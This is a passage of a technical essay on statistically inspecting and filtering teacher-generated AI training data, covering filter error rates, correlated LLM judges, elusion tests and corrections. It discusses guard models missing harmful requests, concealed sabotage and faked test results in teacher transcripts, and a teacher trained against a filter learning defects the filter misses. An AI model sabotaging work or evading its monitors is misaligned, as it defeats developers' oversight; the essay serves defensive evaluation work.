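A developer with access to a model's token probabilities can also prove a minimum rate of harmful output on a given prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that the model writes that text. Their search follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. If it finds two harmful openings, one with a probability of 3 in 10 million and the other 1 in 10 million, the model's harm rate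 on that prompt is at least 4 in 10 million, since unexplored branches can only add to the total.

The baseline for the tree search was the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives exact binomial limits from random samples. In four experiments with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, random sampling found no harmful responses at any setting, so the interval's lower limit was always zero and its upper limit was between 4% and 28%. For a request for the ingredients of an explosive, the tree search proved that one of Meta's Llama models had a harm rate of at least 4 in 10 million at the standard sampling temperature.

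The small budget put random sampling at a disadvantage in the comparison. The upper limit of 26% in the first experiment corresponds to just 12 responses. The proof also depends on the judge, which in three of the experiments was a list of forbidden words and could count a harmless mention as harm. Most importantly for acceptance, the search gives no upper limit. A lower bound of 4 in 10 million is compatible with a true rate of 1%, so the search can show that a teacher is capable of a defect but not that the defect is rare enough to accept the teacher.

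### What a targeted search can show

Red-teamers and developers often search for bad behaviour without recording how much their methods favoured finding it. Such a search can prove that a defect exists, but without that record they can't weight the results to estimate how common defects are. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for a failure can turn up cases too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

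One confirmed act of sabotage in a dataset may be enough to reject the lot. The same act elicited from the teacher model with an unusual prompt is weaker evidence about the dataset, which may contain no similar prompt. In either case, a developer can treat items with similar prompts or tools as a suspect group, then randomly sample both that group and the rest of the lot to estimate how common the sabotage is.

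## Filters as imperfect inspection of every item

A filter checks every item, so defects escape only when the filter passes them, not because they were left out of a sample. The result depends on three numbers: the lot's defect rate p, the filter's miss rate m (the share of defects it passes) and its false alarm rate f (the share of good items it flags).

### The residual defect rate

Defects that pass the filter make up a share p × m of the original lot. Good items that pass make up (1 − p) × (1 − f). The residual defect rate q is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

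q = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the example of a million items, p is 0.1%, m is 10% and f is 1%. The filter passes 100 of the 1,000 defects. It flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good items and passes the other 989,010. The residual rate q is the share of defects among the items that pass, which is 100 / 989,110, or about 0.01%. When defects are rare, q is close to p × m, so a filter with a 10% miss rate makes them about ten times rarer.

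The same filter gives these results for other lots of a million items:

| Defect rate before filtering | Defects that pass | Good items lost | Share of flagged items that are defects | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.010% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.0010% |

At a defect rate of 0.1%, 92% of the flagged items are good, because good items outnumber defects by 999 to 1 and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them. The filter still removes 90% of the defects. A developer who finds almost nothing wrong in a few dozen flagged items might think the filter is broken, but relaxing it would be a mistake if the aim is to catch rare defects.

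False alarms hardly change q, but they change what the student learns. Losing 1% of the good items would matter little if the losses were spread evenly, but they usually aren't. A filter for sabotaged code will tend to flag lessons on computer security. If 20,000 of the million items are about security and 6,000 of those are false alarms, the student loses 30% of its material on that subject.

### Moving the threshold

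Most filters give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more defects and flags more good items. To see the size of the trade, suppose the scores of good items follow a bell curve, and the scores of defects follow another of the same width, centred 3.6 standard deviations higher. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate then has a miss rate of 10%, as in the example. Other thresholds give:

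| False alarm rate | Miss rate | Defects that pass | Good items lost | Share of flagged items that are defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | about 300 | 999 | 41% |
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 99,900 | 1.0% |

Raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% discards about 45 good items for each additional defect removed, and raising it from 1% to 10% discards about 1,000. A developer may still accept that loss to remove concealed sabotage, since generated text is cheap, but not to remove clumsy formatting.

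Real filters for dangerous material are often fairly strict. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text. Only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it removed over 8% of the training data. If those figures all describe the same data, about 3.6% of it was hazardous and the false alarm rate was about 4.6%. With the same error rates and a defect rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the flagged text would be hazardous.

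A developer can also make a filter stricter by widening the category it removes. Shilov and colleagues did this while trying to keep biology out of a small model trained on Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They found that a model trained on unfiltered data could match either filtered model on biology with about 95% less computation. On the three neighbouring subjects, it could match the weakly filtered model with 7% less computation and the strictly filtered one with 67% less. Widening the filter therefore removed little more knowledge of biology but much more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects.

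The unit of filtering also matters. Rathi and Radford used a classifier that flagged 18% of documents as medical, but by their token labels only half of the text in those documents was medical. Removing whole documents would therefore have discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text.

### Measured error rates

The miss rate of 10% is only an illustration, and some measured rates are much worse. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. Each guard's threshold gave a false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary user prompts. The test set had 647 harmful requests in three wordings, and Karne also recorded which of them Google's Gemma 4 31B would answer. On the wording that Gemma answered most often (340 of the 647), the guards had these miss rates:

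| Guard model | Requests Gemma refused | Requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45% | 74% |
| WildGuard | 37% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 37% | 45% |

A harmful answer can enter a dataset only if the teacher gives it, so a guard adds no protection by catching requests the teacher refuses. At miss rates of 45% to 96%, 450 to 960 of the 1,000 defects in the example would survive. A dataset filter would probably miss fewer, because it can read the answer as well as the request, while Karne's guards read only the request. Fine-tuning can also lower the miss rate. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on suitable examples, it caught 89% of the answered requests in the test, up from 24%.

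LLM judges that check the quality of generated text miss fewer bad items but raise many false alarms. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) used GPT-5 Nano to filter facts and questions for a benchmark, then had eight researchers judge 480 of the items by the same rules. The fact filter caught 89.6% of the items that the researchers rejected, and the researchers rejected 57.5% of the items it flagged. For the question filter, the figures were 83.6% and 50.8%.

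Those catch rates depend on how Cho and Lee chose their sample, which was half flagged items and half passed ones. They rejected eight of the 120 facts that the filter had passed, or 6.7%. If the filter had flagged only 10% of a lot, the same results would mean that it caught about half of the bad items, because passed items would outnumber flagged ones nine to one. Estimating m for a real lot therefore requires a sample designed for that purpose.

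*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a residual rate for an image safety filter. Of 7.85 million images that the filter had admitted to a training set, 1.0%, or about 78,500, were still classed as unsafe by majority verdict.

### Filters in series

An obvious response to a high miss rate is to add another filter and remove any item that either one flags. If two filters each miss 10% of defects and their misses are independent, only 1% of defects get past both. But filters tend to miss the same items. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates, and let r be the correlation between the misses. The probability that both filters miss a defect is the product of the miss rates plus their covariance. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no outcome with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). So

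joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With two miss rates of 10% and r = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second filter misses 10% of all defects but 55% of those that got past the first. In the million-item example, it removes 45 more defects instead of the 90 a developer might expect. If it has a 1% false alarm rate, and its false alarms are independent of the first filter's, it also removes about 9,900 more good items.

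A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLM judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two judges are both wrong if each is wrong 8% of the time, compared with 0.64% for independent judges. That is about 7.4 times as high, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured.

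The correlation among ten weaker judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompt styles) was lower, at 0.21. The formula for the effective size of a clustered sample also applies to judges and gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a greater loss, with nine judges equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones.

Using a second judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. But among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared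 ordinary LLM judges with cheaper, faster models built for grading. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors, so passing items from one type to the other gained little.

A panel that mixed strong and weak models did better than a panel of strong models alone. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of open-weight ones. On a set of safety comparisons, the three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven judges also reached 71% by majority vote, the best of any panel on that set. These judges were choosing between two responses, so their error rates don't separate misses from false alarms. Letting a weak judge veto any item would also remove a lot of good text.

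A second filter should be compared with lowering the first filter's threshold to give the same false alarm rate. Karne made this comparison on 344 harmful requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another. The best single guard missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108, but had a combined false alarm rate of 1.8%. With its threshold lowered to match that rate, the single guard missed 116, only eight more than the pair. When Karne held the total false alarm rate to 1%, removing everything that either of two guards flagged never did better than using the best guard alone.

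### Defects of unequal visibility

Misses are correlated partly because some defects are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 99% of defects are obvious, and a filter misses 1% of those. The other 1% are so well hidden that it always misses them. Of 1,000 defects, the filter passes about 10 of the 990 obvious ones and all 10 of the hidden ones. Its recall (the share of defects it catches) is 98%, but half of the remaining defects are hidden ones.

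A second filter with the same weakness removes nearly all of the remaining obvious defects and none of the hidden ones. About 10 defects are left, compared with 0.4 if the filters' misses were independent across all defects. The mixture of obvious and hidden defects alone produces a correlation of 0.5 between the filters' misses, even though their mistakes on any one obvious defect are independent. A third filter of this type would remove about 0.1 defects on average and, with a 1% false alarm rate, would discard almost 10,000 good items.

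Real filters also differ widely in what they catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' filters caught most planted flaws of some kinds but fewer than half of others. In Karne's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged between 15% and 94% of the same 647 requests, depending on how they were worded. A single recall figure is therefore an average over the mix of defects in the test set. If a developer tests the filter above only on obvious defects, it will score 99%, and the test won't show how many hidden defects it misses.

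Filtering also changes the mix of defects in the student's training data. In this example, hidden defects make up 1% of all defects before filtering and 50% after. The defects left in the filtered lot are rarer and harder to detect, so an inspector may need a stronger judge as well as a larger sample.

### Students trained on imperfectly filtered data

Two studies deliberately made a filter worse and trained models on what it let through. Shilov and colleagues used a dataset of simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set the miss rate exactly. They trained models with 64 million parameters on the remaining text and measured how well the models predicted Spanish.

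Filtering worked well when it caught every Spanish story and weakened quickly once a few got through. But even a 1% miss rate left about 7 million Spanish tokens, given that a 20% miss rate left 144 million. That is roughly 1.5% of the remaining data, about 150 times the residual rate in the example of a million items. The experiment therefore shows that a low miss rate is not enough when the unwanted material is common, but it provides little evidence about what happens when only one remaining item in 10,000 is bad.

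Shilov and colleagues also tested a method that tolerates misses better. It confines what the model learns from flagged text to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Much of what the model learns from unflagged Spanish ends up in the same parameters. With a miss rate of 20%, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens, rather than 144 million. When they varied the miss rate and false alarm rate together, filtering matched this method at removing Spanish only if it missed nothing. The method also slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation in the Wikipedia experiment.

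Rathi and Radford started with a classifier for medical text that agreed with their reference labels 89% of the time, and flipped some of its labels at random. Flipping 10% of them raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The first small increases in error did the most damage, and further increases did progressively less. Random flips add both misses and false alarms, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

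They also found that lowering the threshold and accepting the losses was a partial remedy. They tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters suppressed medical knowledge more and also harmed other abilities, but larger models recovered more of those abilities by learning from the remaining text.

The two papers differ on whether filtering becomes easier or harder for larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on token-filtered text was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because research on deliberately poisoned data suggests that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models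 grow. Both could be right, because medical knowledge consists of many facts spread over many documents. A model would learn little of it from a few missed documents, but might learn a single habit, such as faking a test result, from only a few examples.

Neither experiment involved unsafe behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer, since it filtered ordinary chat data and measured how much fine-tuning on it increased a model's misaligned answers. In one comparison, the increase was 0.13 without filtering, 0.12 with an LLM classifier as the filter, and 0.21 after removing a random half of the data. The chat data was mostly harmless, so the classifier may have had few recognisable defects to remove. A filter that also used forecasts of what the data would teach did best or tied for best on all four models tested.

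### Deming's all-or-none rule

Every filter costs something to run, so below some defect rate it is no longer worth using. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers in the 1950s, gave a simple rule for finding that rate. Suppose a fraction p of items are defective, inspecting one item costs k₁, and letting one defect through costs k₂. Inspecting nothing then costs p × k₂ per item on average, so a company should inspect every item if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and none if p is smaller.

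SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every incoming circuit at $0.30 each, although only 0.015% were defective and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30. The break-even defect rate was 0.30/30, or 1%, so the tests wasted almost $18 for every 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

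This rule does not use sampling, because when a process is stable and its defect rate is known, inspecting a sample reveals nothing about the items outside it. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, gives the example of a supplier with three defects in its last million parts. A new lot of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. A clean sample of 260 parts raises that chance to only 99.7%, and raising it to 99.9% takes a clean sample of 760.

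Deming's rule assumes that inspection makes no mistakes. A filter does make mistakes, so its cost has to include the good items it discards, and its benefit only the defects it catches. If running the filter costs a tenth of a cent per item and each good item cost five cents to generate, filtering the million items costs $1,000 and discards about $500 of good text. It removes 900 defects, at about $1.67 each. If an expert then reads all 989,110 remaining items at $5 each, the cost is about $4.9 million for at most 100 defects, or more than $49,000 each. These prices are invented, but they show why a developer might filter every item cheaply and still have good reason not to have an expert read all the items that remain.

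Baudin calls Deming's formula logically sound but says that k₂, the cost of accepting a defect, is difficult to assess, even in manufacturing. Training data adds another problem, because the harm from one more defect probably depends on how many others get through. If a student ignores 10 examples of sabotage but learns from 250, no single value of k₂ is right. The rule also assumes that a final test will catch any product with a defective part, so that someone can replace the part, but a developer who finds a bad habit in a trained student can't pull out the items that caused it.

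Deming's condition that the process be stable is also hard to meet. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology for a manufacturer, points out that the rule holds only if the company continuously monitors the process and excludes batches made while it was out of control. A teacher model with a new set of prompts is more like a new supplier, and Baudin advises inspecting everything from new suppliers until they have earned trust. Sampling also becomes useful again when defect rates vary from lot to lot, because a sample then carries information about the rest of its lot.

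### Repairing the teacher

Deming's broader objection to inspection was that it comes too late. In his third point, as summarised in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he tells managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and build quality into the product instead. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, notes that Deming credited the idea to Harold Dodge, the co-inventor of acceptance sampling, who said, "You can not inspect quality into a product."

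Manufacturers broadly accepted this advice but did not stop inspecting. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, observes that final testing never disappeared, even from car making. Papadakis describes several factories where inspecting every item saved money and was still necessary after long efforts to improve the process. Hunter adds that inspection results are useful for judging whether a process has changed or an attempted improvement has worked. The objection is also weaker for text than for televisions, since deleting a bad transcript improves the dataset and takes very little effort.

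Unlike tightening the filter, improving the teacher can reduce defects without discarding more good items. Suppose a developer wants no more than 10 defects to remain in the million items. Lowering the filter's threshold achieves this but discards 99,900 good items. Reducing the teacher's defect rate from 0.1% to 0.01% achieves it with the original threshold, at which the filter discards only about 10,000 good items.

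Repair makes most sense when someone can find the cause of the defects. If most of the flagged transcripts come from tasks whose tests have a loophole, closing the loophole removes both the obvious cases and the hidden ones. NVIDIA did something similar when it deleted the project histories that its coding agent could have copied answers from. Repair is also the better choice when the filter misses most defects of a given kind, or when its false alarms would remove most of the data on a subject the student needs.

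A filter may not help at all if the problem is the teacher's general disposition. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing the harmful actions from a misbehaving teacher's transcripts did not make the student any less misaligned. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that excluding the unethical act helped only modestly until the teacher also reasoned openly about ethics in its responses.

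Developers can also repair individual items. The rewritten refusals in *GR-SAP* could make a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. The requests that the teacher model answered unsafely are hard cases, and deleting them would have lost the chance to teach the right response.

Repairing a teacher is risky if the developer relies on the filter's own decisions to do it. In the example with 990 obvious defects and 10 hidden ones, training the teacher until the filter flags almost nothing could eliminate the obvious defects and leave all 10 hidden ones, or even teach the teacher to produce more defects that the filter misses. The flag rate would fall in either case. To find out whether the repair worked, the developer needs a sample of the new output and an inspector that played no part in the training.

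## Measuring what the filter missed

A developer needs the filter's miss rate to work out how many defects remain, but can't calculate it from the flagged items alone. Suppose experts read every flagged item in the million-item example and confirm 900 defects. The same flagged items could come from a lot with 1,000 defects, of which the filter missed 10%, or from a lot with 9,000, of which it missed 90%.

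Lawyers face the same problem when they search a client's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study of searches through the records of a train accident. The lawyers and paralegals kept searching until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Of the documents they did find, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake such a high figure for a sign of a thorough search.

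A developer can estimate the miss rate by sampling the items that passed, planting known defects, or comparing what two filters catch. All three methods tend to underestimate it.

### Sampling the items that passed

Lawyers call the first method an elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search excluded, and use the share that is relevant to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed.

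In the example, 989,110 items passed the filter and 100 of them are defects. An inspector who reads 3,000 of the passed items at random will find no defects 74% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with up to about 990 missed defects. Since the filter caught 900, its miss rate could be as high as 52%. The inspector would have to read about 99,000 items to find ten missed defects on average. A better filter leaves fewer defects to find, so its miss rate takes more work to measure.

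The test also counts defects the inspector overlooks as good items, and it covers only one of the places defects can end up. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of document-review specialists, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Human reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and software sets aside the other 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so the review seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Samples of the reviewers' decisions then show that 10% of the "relevant" documents are irrelevant and 40% of the "irrelevant" ones are relevant, so the review actually found 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

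The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in a real archive of 45,004 documents, which Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes as public records from opioid litigation. According to ACEDS, an elusion test indicated that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert who read a random sample of the whole archive, without knowing the earlier decisions, put the figure at 64%. The reviewers had wrongly marked the missing documents as irrelevant, so those documents were never in the unread pile. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but judges in two large American cases have also rejected plans that relied on an elusion test alone.

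The same thing can happen to training data if people check the flagged items and return the apparent false alarms to the dataset. An inspector should therefore sample the returned items as well as those the filter passed. Mixing in some confirmed defects also helps, because inspectors who know that a filter has already passed everything may expect to find nothing.

### Planting known defects

Planting known defects takes far fewer items. Suppose a developer writes 300 defective items, mixes them into the lot, and finds that the filter catches 270. The estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. The developer must then remove all 300, including the 30 the filter passed, before training the student.

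Planting defects in the data measures the filter's miss rate for those defects, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. People can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they think of, and the filter's designers have probably thought of the same kinds. If the teacher's own defects are subtler, the true miss rate will be higher than the measured one.

The share of planted defects that a filter catches can also depend on the teacher model. Using the same judge, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' filters caught 82% of the source contradictions planted in data from a teacher with 4 billion parameters, but only 20% of those in data from a teacher with 1.7 billion. A developer who changes teachers should therefore repeat the test.

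The rejection rate for unplanted items is a poor estimate of the false alarm rate. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined their filters with a system for repairing failed items, the combined system still rejected 29 to 40% of the unplanted ones. They point out that some of those items may have had natural flaws, so the filters may have been right to reject them.

### Capture and recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Two filters can serve as the two catches. Suppose experts confirm 900 defects among the items flagged by one filter and 800 among those flagged by another, with 760 in both groups. The first filter caught 760 of the second filter's 800 defects, or 95%. If it also caught 95% of all defects, the total is

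900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

Together, the filters found 940 different defects (900 + 800 − 760), so the estimate implies that about 7 escaped both.

The calculation assumes that a defect caught by one filter is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. Suppose the lot also contains 53 defects that neither filter can detect. The true total is then 1,000, but the counts of 900, 800 and 760 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 947. That estimate is only 5% below the true total, but it implies that 7 defects escaped both filters when 60 did, and that the first filter missed 5% of defects when it missed 10%. Because filters tend to miss the same defects, the method will usually understate how many remain.

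The estimate can also be far too high if the filters detect different flaws or the counts include false alarms. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a filter that compared answers with their sources flagged 26% of items, a general quality filter flagged 54%, and 18% were flagged by both. Putting those raw counts into the formula would imply that about 80% of the items were defective.

The formula also works with human annotators in place of filters. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Two annotators independently read 80 of its conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 the annotators found between them. This estimate is rough because the counts are small and both annotators may have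 overlooked the same subtle defects.

### Sampling plans with a fallible inspector

The inspector of a sample has a miss rate and a false alarm rate too. If m and f now stand for the inspector's rates, the share of items the inspector calls defective is the apparent defect rate:

a = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts the defects the inspector recognises, and the second counts the false alarms. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, take their method for correcting a sampling plan from a 1973 paper by Collins, Case and Bennett. The method replaces *p* with *a* in the binomial formula for the probability of acceptance.

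Their example is a plan with n = 150 and c = 5, and an inspector who misses 15% of defects and flags 1% of good items. The binomial formula gives these probabilities of acceptance:

| Inspector | Lot with 2% defects | Lot with 6% defects |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 92% | 11% |
| Misses 15% of defects | 96% | 22% |
| Flags 1% of good items | 71% | 5% |
| Makes both mistakes | 78% | 10% |

An inspector that misses unsafe examples doubles the chance of accepting the worse lot, and one that flags safe examples as unsafe rejects the better lot much more often. When the inspector makes both kinds of error, the worse lot's chance of acceptance is nearly the same as with error-free inspection, but the better lot's is still lower. The two probabilities are then closer together, so the operating characteristic curve is flatter.

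When defects are rare, false alarms far outnumber real detections. With p = 0.01%, m = 10% and f = 1%, the apparent defect rate is 1.01%, nearly all of it from false alarms. Under the plan n = 300, c = 0, a perfect inspector would accept such a lot 97% of the time, but this inspector accepts it only 5% of the time. This inspector would also accept a lot with no defects only about 5% of the time. Raising the sample to 3,000 would make the inspector reject almost every lot.

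A developer could allow for the expected false alarms by raising c, but the sample would then have to be much larger. A perfect inspector needs about 5,300 items to tell a defect rate of 0.01% from 0.1%, with risks of 5% and 10%. An inspector with these error rates needs about 138,000, even if the developer knows the false alarm rate exactly.

A second review of the flagged items works better. In a sample of 3,000, the first inspector flags about 30 good items. An expert can read all the flagged items carefully, and only confirmed defects count against the lot. This removes most of the false alarms but recovers none of the defects the first inspector missed, and the expert may wrongly clear others. If each reviewer misses 10% of the defects they see, together they recognise 81%. A sample with no confirmed defects must then contain about 3,700 items, instead of 3,000, to rule out a defect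 rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can rearrange the formula for the apparent rate to recover the true one:

p = (a − f) / (1 − m − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well for common defects. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on instructions for AI agents, reports that a scanner flagged 26.1% of the instructions. On 200 labelled examples, the scanner had a miss rate of 17.5% and a false alarm rate of 5.8%. The corrected rate was 26.5%, close to the original figure because the misses and false alarms almost balanced.

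For rare defects, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example of a million items, a judge with m = 10% and f = 1% would flag 1.089% of the lot. A small error in the assumed false alarm rate changes the answer completely:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected defect rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% (the true value) | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate how uncertain a corrected rate is. Suppose the judge examines n items, and the developer measures its error rates on n_g known good items and n_d known defects. Rewritten for defect rates, their variance formula is

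variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n_g + p² × m(1 − m)/n_d] / (1 − m − f)²

When p is small, the middle term dominates, so the developer should spend most of the labelling effort on good items. Even so, if the judge examines all million items and the developer measures f on 10,000 good ones, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points, slightly more than the true rate of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, since rates outside that range are impossible. If a developer likewise sets a negative estimate to zero, that zero isn't evidence that the lot is clean.

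*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a language model to find pregnant women in police reports of road crashes. It calls the corrected count "meaningless" when only about one report in a thousand is a true case, so it first narrows the reports with a search and applies the correction only to the hits, 78% of which are true cases. A developer could do the same with a group of suspect items, but the corrected figure would leave out any defects outside that group.

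The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. The coffee-ordering agent's automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that an apparent rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the miss rate.

### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the labelled examples contain a different share of defects from the lot, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an item is truly good or bad. In practice, the verdict may also depend on who wrote the item.

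Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two models' answers to exam questions. The paper measured judge quality as J = 1 − m − f, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error. In the worst case, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one of them produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A developer who compares two teachers should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately on each.

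Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, was more stable. It starts with the defect rate in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the whole set and on that sample. This avoids dividing by J. But if defects are rare, a labelled sample of ordinary size will usually contain none, so the method can't make up for a lack of known defects.

Error rates can also vary within a single lot. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a judge may make more mistakes on high-risk material, so test items chosen for convenience can give the wrong correction. It recommends drawing test items by the same random method as the main sample and giving them the same weights. Human inspectors' error rates may also change with the number of defects they encounter, a possibility modelled in *Signal detection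 for human error correction in quality control* (1995). A person's miss rate on a test set with 20% planted defects might therefore differ from their miss rate on a lot with 0.01%.

### Several inspectors

Another remedy is to have several inspectors judge each sampled item. Maisano and colleagues compare two ways of combining the inspectors' verdicts. An item counts as good under the majority rule if most inspectors pass it, and under the unanimity rule only if all of them do.

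They invent five inspectors of luxury clothing, from an experienced professional to a nervous beginner. In the middle of three scenarios, the inspectors' false alarm rates range from 6% to 30% and their miss rates from 5.5% to 44.5%. If their mistakes are independent, these rates combine as follows:

| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five inspectors | 19% | 23.5% |
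| Majority | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Unanimity | 66% | 0.02% |

The majority rule reduces both kinds of error, and Maisano and colleagues find that it keeps the operating characteristic curve close to that of a perfect inspector. The unanimity rule almost never passes a defect, but one inspector's mistake is enough to reject a good item, so even excellent lots usually fail. Maisano and colleagues consider the unanimity rule reasonable only when inspectors make few mistakes and the buyer wants extreme caution.

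Neither rule suits rare unsafe behaviour on its own. With a false alarm rate of 4.3%, the majority would flag about 129 good items in a sample of 3,000. It could also outvote the one inspector who noticed concealed sabotage. If the inspectors rarely raise false alarms, a better rule is to let any one of them send an item to an expert, and to count the item against the lot only if the expert confirms the defect.

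Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors' mistakes may not be independent, because several inspectors may misjudge the same type of flaw. Language models used as judges share many errors. If all five judges overlook a certain kind of sabotage, it passes under either rule, and the estimated miss rate of 0.02% is far too low.

### Agreement between judges

A developer cannot measure a filter's miss rate by running it again on the items it passed. With the same settings and no randomness, the filter will flag none of them, however many defects it missed. Varying the prompt may expose some unstable verdicts, but not the defects that the model consistently misses.

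Using a second model is better, but agreement between the two is a poor measure of accuracy. If 0.1% of a lot is defective, two judges that pass everything agree on every item and are right about 99.9% of them, but miss every defect. *From Procedures to Permissions* supports its judge with the 91% agreement between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, which has a similar weakness. A random sample of 100 trajectories would include only about three in which GLM-5.2 found a protected-file violation. Even if the second judge had passed all three, overall agreement would have fallen by at most three percentage points. Most of the 91% therefore reflects the judges' verdicts on more common matters, such as whether the work was complete.

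The two people who read the coffee-ordering conversations agreed on 90% of them. But one found only 8 of the 15 defective conversations that the other had marked, which suggests that this reader missed nearly half of the defective ones. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a fairer summary than the 90% figure, but it still counts defects that both readers missed as agreement.

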